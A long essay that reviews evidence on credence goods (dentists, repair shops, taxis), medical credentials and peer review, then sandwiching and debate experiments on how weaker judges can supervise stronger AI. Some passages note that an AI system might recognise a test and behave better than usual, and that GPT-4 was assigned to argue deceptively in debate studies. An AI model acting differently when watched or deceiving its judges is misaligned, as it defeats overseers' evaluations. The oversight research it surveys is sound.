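Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when the seller of a service the client cannot judge will be honest. In their model, a client doesn't know whether he has a minor problem, which a cheap treatment fixes, or a major one, which needs an expensive treatment. Since the expensive treatment fixes both, he learns that he got the wrong treatment only if he had the major problem and received the cheap one. The seller can cheat him by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), or doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one (overcharging).

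The two most important protections are liability and verifiability. Liability means the seller cannot get away with a treatment that leaves the problem unsolved, for instance because the law would make her compensate the client. Verifiability means the client can tell which treatment she carried out, though not whether he needed it. Drivers who ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot are trying to verify the repair, which works only if they can recognise the part.

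In an invented example, an adjustment costs a garage 100 euros, a new engine costs it 400, and one car in three needs a new engine.

| Protection | How the garage could cheat | Prices that remove the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability only | Do whichever job has the larger mark-up | The same mark-up on both, such as 150 and 450 |
| Liability only | Do the cheapest job that works and bill for an engine | One price for either job, such as 200 |
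| Both | Fit engines that nobody needs | A mark-up on the engine no larger than on the adjustment |
| Neither | Adjust every car and bill for an engine | None |

Sellers choose prices with equal mark-ups because clients can work out their motives from the price list. If an engine made the garage a profit of 200 euros and an adjustment 50, a client would expect to be told that he needed an engine, and would pay less for the advice or go elsewhere. With equal mark-ups, the garage gains nothing by lying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that a seller with nothing to gain will tell the truth. They also assume that clients know the seller's costs, which they admit is a very strong assumption.

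At a single price of 200 euros, the garage makes 100 on each adjustment and loses 200 on each engine, so it breaks even on two adjustments and one engine. If a second diagnosis is cheap, a rival can offer adjustments alone for 150, leaving the first garage with the engines. The full result therefore requires clients to stay with the seller who diagnosed them. It also requires them to be alike in what they are likely to need and what a repair is worth to them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that clients are never exactly alike. When they differ, a seller without competitors may give some a careful diagnosis and sell others the expensive treatment without one.

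If clients have neither protection, they can expect the cheap treatment whatever price they pay, and the market may collapse. A seller's concern for her reputation may still restrain her.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory test of the theory with 936 participants. In theory, either liability or verifiability is enough to protect clients, but in the experiment liability had a crucial effect and verifiability at best a minor one. Competition lowered prices, but it did not make treatment more efficient unless sellers were liable. Perhaps verifiability had little effect because it requires clients to infer a seller's motives from her mark-ups, and participants found this hard. The result is bad news for medical patients, because liability depends on somebody noticing that a treatment failed. A driver notices when his car won't start,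 but if a surgeon advises waiting and the patient dies a year later, her family may never know whether an operation would have saved her.

### Undercover clients

For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a man in his twenties for a check-up with 180 licensed dentists, chosen at random from the 865 practising in the canton of Zurich. The visits took place in 2016, and he gave each dentist the same X-ray. He had a slight patch of decay between two teeth that had not got past the enamel, and Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a patch. Four dentists who examined him for the researchers agreed independently that he should keep brushing and come back in a year. Of the 180 dentists, 50 (28%) recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six fillings each, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and between them they wanted to fill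 at least 13 different teeth.

Some of these dentists may have been dishonest and others may have misread the X-ray. Those who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after six working days on average, and the others after ten. This fits the idea that dentists with few patients recommend unnecessary treatment to get more work. But a dentist may also have few patients because he is bad at his job, and the researchers concede that they cannot rule out diagnostic error. Their best evidence that error was not the only cause is that the advice varied with the patient's clothes. When the patient wore a good suit and an expensive watch, 9 of 45 dentists recommended a filling. When he wore cheap clothes and carried an old backpack, 17 of 45 did, although the X-ray was the same. These are small numbers, and the gap disappeared in the 90 visits in which he also mentioned an online second opinion.

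Swiss dentists have to display their price level in the practice, but only 39% of them did. Those who did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling, after adjusting for other differences. Patients who know nothing about teeth can still look for the notice, which may be a sign of whether the dentist follows rules.

The 28% figure comes from one patient with one condition and covers only unnecessary treatment, so it is not a general rate of bad advice among dentists. The researchers could not ethically test how many dentists would fail to offer a filling to a patient who needed one.

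Gottschalk and his co-authors also calculated when a second opinion is worth paying for, given that a check-up cost 93 francs on average. A patient whose dentist has recommended a filling should see another dentist if he originally thought the chance of needing one was below 47%. This assumes that the two dentists' mistakes are independent. If 30% of patients need a filling and dentists always notice when they do, the chance that a patient needs one is about 60% after one recommendation and about 85% after two.

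Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter sent undercover customers to 61 repair shops in Austria with computers they had deliberately given the same fault, a bad memory module, as Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes. The customers followed identical scripts, except that half of them said they had insurance. Repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain a gap that depends on who pays. A study by Lu, which Gottschalk and his co-authors discuss, supports the same conclusion about doctors in Chinese hospitals, who wrote costlier prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when they received kickbacks on the drugs.

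Financial incentives do not always harm the client. Gottschalk and his co-authors also describe a large study in India by Das and colleagues, in which 70% of health care providers gave undercover patients some unnecessary treatment. But doctors who worked in both public and private clinics gave better care in their private ones.

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Athens in which passengers posed as strangers to the city. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours. Passengers who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. In theory, detours should be the only risk, because a meter shows what the driver did and paying on arrival makes him finish the job, but a meter is little help to a passenger who doesn't know which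 tariff applies. The passengers' apparent income seemed to make no difference, unlike the Zurich patient's clothes.

These results suggest that clients could protect themselves by appearing to know more, but the medical evidence on this is mixed. Currie and colleagues, cited by Gottschalk and colleagues, sent students with the same flu-like complaints to doctors in Chinese hospitals. When the students showed that they knew when antibiotics are inappropriate, the share who received them fell from 64% to 39%. The Zurich patient told half of his dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice. Of those dentists, 24 of 90 recommended a filling, against 26 of the other 90. Some of the dentists he told seem to have charged him for the extra conversation, since 18 of their 90 bills included unnecessary diagnostic items, against 9 of the other 90.

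The students' knowledge may have worked because it was a general rule that plainly covered the case. The Zurich patient could only raise the prospect of another opinion about his own teeth, and a dentist can usually explain why he disagrees with a colleague who has never looked in the patient's mouth. He may well respond the same way to a patient who brings an AI system's opinion.

### Clients who are experts themselves

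Undercover studies show how sellers treat clients who seem ignorant, but to measure the effect of real expertise, researchers have compared laypeople with clients who share some of the seller's training. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. However, doctors may want fewer operations than other people do, or face different prices.

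*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) used birth records from California and Texas to compare mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean. If 300 in 1,000 of the other mothers had one, about 270 in 1,000 of the doctors would. Only a quarter of the difference arose because doctors chose different hospitals or obstetricians.

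Johnson and Rehavi also compared hospitals with different financial incentives. Some belong to health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed price per member and so gain less from an extra operation. The incentives had a large effect on how often mothers who were not doctors had caesareans, but little effect on mothers who were. The mothers who were doctors also had better health outcomes, which suggests that obstetricians were not denying them operations they needed. This comparison is the clearest evidence that expertise protects clients from an adviser's financial interests.

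Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, found that medical knowledge protected patients much less. They measured how closely patients' care followed guidelines, both for treatments worth having and for treatments that rarely are. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, they used ten years of insurance claims from the US Military Health System. When doctors were patients, their care followed the guidelines only slightly more closely than other patients' care did, and not on every measure.

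The three economists suggested, in a passage quoted by The Hospitalist, that even nearly fully informed patients may defer to the doctor treating them. If so, their study shows how little expert patients use their knowledge more than it shows what that knowledge would be worth if they used it. The two studies also measured different things. A caesarean is one large decision that a mother can argue about, and in many hospitals it brings in extra money. Guidelines cover many small decisions, including tests that a busy doctor forgets to order and the patient doesn't think to request. If most of the doctors in the military study earned a fixed salary, they also had less financial incentive to overtreat, so informed patients had less to resist. A dermatologist giving birth also knows more about childbirth than most mothers but less than an obstetrician.

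Knowledge made a clearer difference in shops, where the buyer has no adviser to defer to. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) compared purchases of national brands and shops' own brands when the products were physically the same. Pharmacists chose the national brand of headache remedy 9% of the time, and the average consumer 26%. For staples such as salt and sugar, the share of spending that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who were not chefs. The study covered 50 categories of health product and 241 of food and drink. It attributed a sizable share of the extra price of national health brands to misinformation and related mistakes, but a much smaller share for most food and drink.

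Headache remedies are an easy case, however, because a shopper who learns that the cheaper tablet contains the same drug can act on that fact without studying pharmacy. The only comparable fact anyone could have given the Zurich patient about his X-ray was a diagnosis.

### Somebody has to know the right answer

All of these clients dealt with human sellers, who wanted money but were restrained by law, conscience and the fear of losing customers. In Zurich, 130 of 180 dentists recommended no filling, although a filling would have earned them money and the patient could not have caught them. A superhuman system might have neither the dentists' temptations nor their scruples, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often it would mislead people. They are more useful as a warning about the companies that would sell its advice, because those companies would also want money.

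The studies also depended on somebody who knew what the client needed. Gottschalk and his co-authors could call a filling unnecessary because four dentists had examined the patient and the guidelines covered his case. Without a qualified grader, they would have seen 130 dentists disagree with 50 and could have judged which group was right only by its size.

The best available graders of a superhuman system would be people who are right less often than it is. In the earlier example, where the system is right on 95 of 100 questions and the specialist on 90, she would mark nine of the system's answers wrong, and seven of those would be right. She would also miss three of the system's five mistakes, because she made the same ones. Comparing lay clients with expert clients would not work either, because no group of patients would know as much about the system's advice as doctors know about childbirth.

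Kerschbamer and his co-authors could judge the repairs without being better technicians than the people in the shops, because they had put the bad memory module there themselves. Testers can do the same to an AI system, for example by planting an error in a program and asking the system to find it. This works only for faults that people know how to make. It also requires that the system cannot tell a planted fault from a real one. A shop that had recognised the researchers would probably have sent them a fair bill, and an AI system that recognises a test may likewise behave better than usual.

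Comparing insured with uninsured customers required even less knowledge. If a shop charges more for the same repair when an insurer is paying, something is wrong with its bills, even if no one knows the right price. Testers could likewise give an AI system pairs of cases that differ only in who pays, though they would miss any mistake it made in both. A few of the Austrian shops told customers to replace the whole computer, about equally often with and without insurance. The comparison could not show that this advice was wrong, but the researchers knew it was because they knew about the memory module.

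## What credentials and peer review detect

A client who cannot judge a service can still check the provider's credentials. In medicine, researchers can test how well certification predicts patient survival, because hospitals record which doctor treated each patient and who died.

### Exam scores and deaths

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 American hospitalists (doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay) who had recently finished their training and taken the internal medicine certification exam. They linked the doctors' scores to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, and compared the patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores with those of doctors in the bottom quarter.

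| Outcome | Average for all patients | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower |
| Return to hospital within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 16.6% | no clear difference |

The last column shows relative differences in low death rates. Of 1,000 average patients, 35 die within a week, and 8% fewer would be about 32. After 30 days the gap is still about three patients per 1,000, so it seems to arise in the first week and then stay the same.

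Gray and his co-authors compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients, so the result can't be due to good hospitals hiring high scorers. Doctors who score well may also be more careful, and that care, rather than their knowledge, may have saved the patients. The distinction hardly matters to a patient who only wants to know which doctor is safer. A bigger concern is that the lead author works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the exam, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). The board has an interest in showing that its exam matters, although it does not control the death records.

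Supervisors who had watched the same doctors work also rated them, but these ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often than patients of low-rated ones, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and the data were also consistent with about 5% fewer deaths. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which is meant to capture what the exam tests, did not predict outcomes. This weakens the case for Hardwig's advice to ask other physicians about the local cardiologists, because a supervisor has seen far more of a young doctor's work than most colleagues will. However, supervisors may be more candid in private than on a form.

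Patients usually see the certificate but not the score, and older studies of the certificate itself gave mixed results. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 101,251 heart-attack patients in which certified doctors followed good practice more often, but their patients died just as often. In another study, certified doctors' patients survived more often.

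The name of a doctor's medical school is almost useless as a guide to how patients will fare. *Association between physician US News & World Report medical school ranking* (Tsugawa and colleagues, 2018) examined 996,212 emergency admissions of Medicare patients, treated by 30,322 general internists. Patients were as likely to die within 30 days whether their doctor came from one of the ten top-ranked schools or from a school ranked 50th or lower. When schools were ranked for primary care, 15.7% of the first group's patients returned to hospital within 30 days, against 16.1% of the second group's. When schools were ranked for research, that small difference disappeared. One likely reason is that every doctor in the study had to pass the national licensing exams.

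No credential can predict much of a patient's outcome, because the choice of doctor accounts for only part of it. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the US licensing exams, found that differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. A patient may therefore gain more from choosing the right hospital than from comparing doctors' credentials.

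### Why passing an exam means something

A medical exam can include only a few hundred questions, and a doctor will face many thousands of situations it didn't cover. Passing is still good evidence of how a candidate will handle those situations because of the way people learn. Candidates don't know which questions will come up and can't memorise an answer to every possible one, so the easiest way to pass is to learn medicine. They then use that knowledge on the ward, along with abilities that examiners don't bother to test, such as noticing that a patient's wristband has someone else's name on it.

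The inference from passing a professional exam to being competent fails if the candidate stole the questions. It is also weaker for AI systems, because their training data may have included similar questions.

Gray and his co-authors had to compare patient deaths across thousands of doctors with different exam scores to find out whether high scores went with better care. An agency that wanted to validate an exam for AI systems in the same way would have only a few systems to compare.

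An exam needs people who can set the questions and mark the answers. Human examiners could confirm that a superhuman system knows what they know, but when it disagreed with them, it would usually be right and they would mark it wrong.

### Planted errors

Peer review assesses a piece of work, whereas a certificate attests to a person's competence. A journal editor usually sends a paper to a few experts in the field, who look for mistakes and advise whether to publish it. Hardwig doubted that these referees could catch fraud, but their ability to catch ordinary mistakes is easier to measure.

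For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, a reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

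Training some reviewers between papers, either face to face or with a self-taught package, barely helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback for reviewers and found no effect on the quality of reviews, though the trials differed a good deal. Editors can't easily choose better reviewers either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews with the backgrounds of the 306 reviewers. Academic rank and formal training in statistics did not identify the good reviewers. So credentials that help identify good doctors seem to be little help in finding people who are good at checking other people's work.

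The figures from the *BMJ* experiment probably understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. A preliminary study for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, found the *BMJ*'s process effective at detecting errors in studies, but much less effective at detecting mistakes in the ideas behind them. This result may be more favorable than the experiment's partly because a journal's process normally includes editors and more than one reviewer.

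Extra reviewers add less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a paper has nine errors and each reviewer finds 30% of them on average. If every error is equally easy to find, three reviewers working independently will together find about six. But if three of the errors are easy (80% of reviewers find each) and six are hard (5% do), three reviewers will together find fewer than four. Biased randomisation stood out in all three papers, which suggests that some errors are much easier to find than others.

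The chance that review finds a problem also depends on how many errors the paper contains. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each error, they will almost certainly catch at least one in a paper that contains nine. If the paper contains only one, 70% of reviewers will miss it, and all three members of a panel will miss it about a third of the time. Review may therefore be fairly good at stopping bad papers and still let through a good paper with one serious flaw. Christiano thinks research is easier to check than to produce, and Wentworth disagrees. Christiano is probably right about sloppy work, but a capable AI system would more often produce papers with a single serious flaw.

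Schroter and her co-authors knew how to make all of these errors, and the reviewers had the training to recognise them. The reviewers were also about as expert as the people whose papers they usually read. A superhuman system may make mistakes that no reviewer would recognise after any amount of reading, and adding reviewers would not help catch those. Reviewers could still catch the kinds of mistake that people make, such as biased randomisation.

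### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice tested its reviewers by giving the same papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014, re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

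*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The results showed no sign that reviewing had become noisier, as many researchers believed it had, even though the conference had grown more than fivefold since the earlier experiment.

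These figures make peer review look worse at judging correctness than it is. The committees were choosing about a quarter of the submissions, so they had to judge how interesting a paper was as well as whether it was right. In 48% of replies to the organisers' questions about the split decisions, committee members said the paper had been borderline and could have gone either way. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for reviewers who are generally strict or lenient, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

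In some of the disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted turned out to have what the organisers considered a fatal flaw, which they learned of only because a second committee reviewed the papers. A normal conference has no second committee, so nobody knows how many such papers it publishes.

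Cortes and Lawrence also tracked citations of the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers, most of which they traced to other outlets, lower scores went with fewer citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure, since researchers also cite work they think is wrong, but the conclusion is consistent with the planted-error calculations.

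They also warn against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that both chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Likewise, a panel of AI reviewers built on one model would give consistent verdicts that could still be bad.

### Data the reviewers never saw

Referees judge a paper from what the authors have written, and sometimes no outsider has seen the evidence. In May 2020 *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* published studies of Covid-19 patients that used a database from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had collected records from hundreds of hospitals worldwide. The *Lancet* paper linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were then trying against Covid-19, to a higher risk of death, and the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

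Neither the referees nor Surgisphere's academic co-authors had examined the hospital records. Outside scientists soon noticed figures that could not be right, such as more Covid-19 deaths in the paper's Australian hospitals than all of Australia had recorded by then. They asked in an open letter to see the data. Surgisphere would not give the full records to independent auditors, and the co-authors withdrew both papers in early June.

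There were many more outsiders than referees, though they were no better as scientists, and some had reason to care about the Australian figures. They could see that something was wrong without Surgisphere's data, by comparing one number in the paper with a public count. This kind of check would also work on a superhuman system wherever its claims overlap with something that people have counted for themselves. A more careful fraudster would have kept the numbers below the official totals. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, describes a well-known earlier failure, in which reviewers for *Science* passed two fraudulent stem cell papers by the Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk.

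### Findings that other people test again

Other scientists test some published results by repeating the studies. The best-known attempt is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials when available. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce. 97% of the original studies had reported one, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were on average half as large.

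The largest recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers in six fields, from economics to sociology. The papers had appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Each test used either new participants or existing data that the original study had not used. A claim counted as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and pointed the same way. By this standard, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% when each paper counted equally regardless of how many claims it contributed. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which means that one variable accounted for about 1% of the variation in the other, down from about 6%.

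For psychology alone, the new rate was 49%, compared with 36% in 2015. The increase may not mean that psychology has improved, because the two projects chose their studies differently, and Tyner and his colleagues found no clear trend by year of publication.

Researchers disagree about how bad these numbers are. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a reply to the project, argues that nobody can call a rate low without saying what rate would be acceptable. Tyner and colleagues grant that the best rate is unknown. Scientists who explore unlikely ideas will produce many false leads and an occasional important discovery, and a field in which everything replicated might be too timid. Tyner and colleagues think the real problem is overconfidence in what journals publish. Overconfidence seems to be the problem for the layperson too, because a single finding of this kind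 that she is about to act on has only about an even chance of replicating, whatever the ideal rate for science may be.

However, a failed repeat does not prove that the original finding was wrong. The researchers applied 13 definitions of success to the same data and got rates from 29% to 75%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the project's results and concluded that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to settle whether the finding is true. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, usually much closer in size to the repeat's result than to the original's. So published studies seem to exaggerate real effects more often than they report effects that don't exist. A successful repeat does not prove the finding right either, because both studies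 may share a faulty measure or the same mistaken explanation.

### When others can redo the work

Rerunning a study's analysis on the same data takes less work than repeating the study, but the data must be available. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers from these fields and found that only 144 had shared their data. They rebuilt the datasets for another 38 from the original sources. They then checked 143 papers and reproduced the published results precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. Papers from journals that require data sharing did better.

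Recent papers are also often hard to reproduce. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final dataset but 28% from the raw data, because with the raw data they also had to work out which cases the original researchers had excluded and how they had built their measures. A referee who reads only the finished paper does not see any of these steps.

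Analysts may make different, equally defensible choices with the same data. *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, a report from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, describes a project in which 457 analysts reanalyzed 100 published studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, but all the analysts assigned to a study agreed with its conclusion in only 34% of the studies.

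Nobody in these projects measured what share of errors referees catch and what share other scientists catch later, but the evidence suggests that much of the correction happens after publication. Referees had passed every paper that failed to replicate, and referees at two journals had also passed the Surgisphere database. The British Psychological Society quotes Brian Nosek, a psychologist who helped lead the 2015 project, describing it as science correcting itself through a community of volunteers. His description is fair, but the correction is slow and patchy. The 2026 project published its results eight to seventeen years after the papers it tested, and most papers are never tested unless somebody wants to build on them.

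People can reasonably rely on only some of the work that passes peer review. An engineer uses a finding because others have used it for years and the bridges stand up, not because two referees liked it. The sciences in these projects have had much less of that kind of use, and their record is correspondingly poor. This weakens one defense of the argument from trust in human experts, that it seems unfair to demand a flawless check on AI when people rely on experts whose reviewers miss two thirds of planted errors.

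This sort of correction also requires less of the checkers than peer review does. A team that repeats an experiment needs to know the claim and how to test it, but does not have to follow the reasoning behind it. People could test a superhuman system's prediction about a drug in this way even if they did not know how the system arrived at it.

Outsiders can check a claim only if it can be tested more than once and they have enough access to test it. If a company publishes its system's success rate but keeps the test cases private, outsiders can't check the result, just as the *Lancet*'s referees couldn't.

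## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger AI

The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the planted errors, although they knew about as much as the people whose papers they usually review. Anyone who assesses a superhuman system's answers will know less than the system does. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Since 2022, researchers have studied it with experiments in which a weak judge has to decide whether a better-informed adviser is right.

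### A model between laypeople and experts

Methods for supervising superhuman systems are hard to test because the testers would need to know which of the system's answers were right. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested testing them on a task at which a model is better than some people and worse than others, such as giving medical advice. Laypeople try to get reliable advice out of the model without help from doctors, and doctors then grade the result. If the advice is as good as what the doctors could have got from the model, the laypeople's method works, at least for that model and that task. Cotra called the design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

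Her example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been trained on a vast amount of medical text but tended to answer like a random internet user. She was less interested in programs like AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than anyone. It probably makes good moves that the best players could not recognise as good, but the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to judge the moves.

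A reader objected that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it. A business owner who knows what he wants but not the law hires a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants, and usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. He is in much the same position as the dental patients in Zurich. Another reader suggested that an easy way to find laypeople for such experiments is to give people who could do the task too little time, or keep a relevant fact from them. Most later researchers did something like this, which limits what we can conclude from their results about superhuman systems.

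Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a first test at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They gave laypeople multiple-choice questions, some from exams for students and professionals and others about a short story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants could question a chatbot as much as they liked, and they also answered similar questions without it.

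| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone | 57% | 59% |
| The model alone, using the best of 20 written-out attempts | 66% | 67% |
| Laypeople using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four laypeople using the model, with their votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Laypeople who used the model did better than the model alone or laypeople alone. They learned to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also checked its answers in ways that didn't require knowing the right answer beforehand. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation containing the answer and then looked it up.

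The model made the participants better judges, but it also made them much more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

Two features of the experiment made the laypeople's task easier than a real supervisor's. They saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could show to the supervisor of a superhuman system. They barely improved as they went along, however. Bowman and his colleagues also excluded the best of the five people in each group, who had outscored the model unaided. The design requires people who know less than the model, but as Bowman and his colleagues point out, the exclusion also makes it harder to see cases in which the model's help is useless.

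Researchers have since tried sandwiching on longer tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the method to non-experts who describe the software they want in ordinary language and have a model build it. The paper measures success by how close they come to what experts could get from the same model.

### Debates about stories

Cotra's readers had suggested withholding a fact, and a long story makes this easy. People who read the story become experts on it, and everyone else has to rely on them. Several groups of researchers therefore used stories to test debate. In the earliest experiments, people played the part of the AI systems.

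In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read science-fiction stories and argue for one of two answers to a question, supported by short quotations. Half of the answers were wrong. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not, and judges did best with the quotations alone.

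In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of replies, because arguments that don't respond to each other are a poor imitation of a debate. They picked the 16 best judges from a trial with 32 and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who had read the arguments and replies were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who saw only the story and the quotations, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without arguments.

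People who knew the stories rated the debate arguments for correct answers as better, on average, than those for wrong ones. But this advantage does not seem to have helped judges who could glance at the story themselves.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and judges knew the adviser might be arguing for the wrong answer.

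Judges reached the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with a single adviser, and the debates were shorter. The amount of text quoted cannot explain the difference in accuracy, because single advisers quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters together. A dishonest adviser could leave out the passage that would have exposed him, but in a debate the opponent could quote it. In about half of their mistakes with a single adviser, judges had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest one.

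When GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used, and it lied badly. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because a clumsy lie is easier to recognize than an honest answer. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

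Michael and his colleagues find this comparison encouraging. When the advisers were skilled students, who argued better than GPT-4, judges were less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two. However, the trend has only two points, and people and a language model differ in more than skill. The changes were also small, both with one adviser and with two.

The comparison is also little help in deciding whether to use debate or believe a good adviser, because the single adviser was wrong half the time by design. If a system with an established record is right on 95% of questions, a layperson who accepts all its answers will do better than a judge who picks the right side in 84% of debates. Debate is more useful when nobody knows the system's record on the kind of question at hand, or when someone suspects it of lying. The argument from trust in human experts is weakest in those cases.

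### Judges who already know something

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues kept the hidden text but used language models as the debaters. Debates between strong models helped both people and weaker models judge correctly. The judges did even better when the researchers tuned the debaters to be more persuasive, which is encouraging because one might expect persuasive debaters to mislead them.

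Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones, including on questions with no hidden text. They also had the judges answer the same questions without an adviser. On questions with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat this baseline, and it could make a judge less accurate if the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debate to decide which of a model's answers to reward in training. Carro and her co-authors report that, on coding and logic tasks, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

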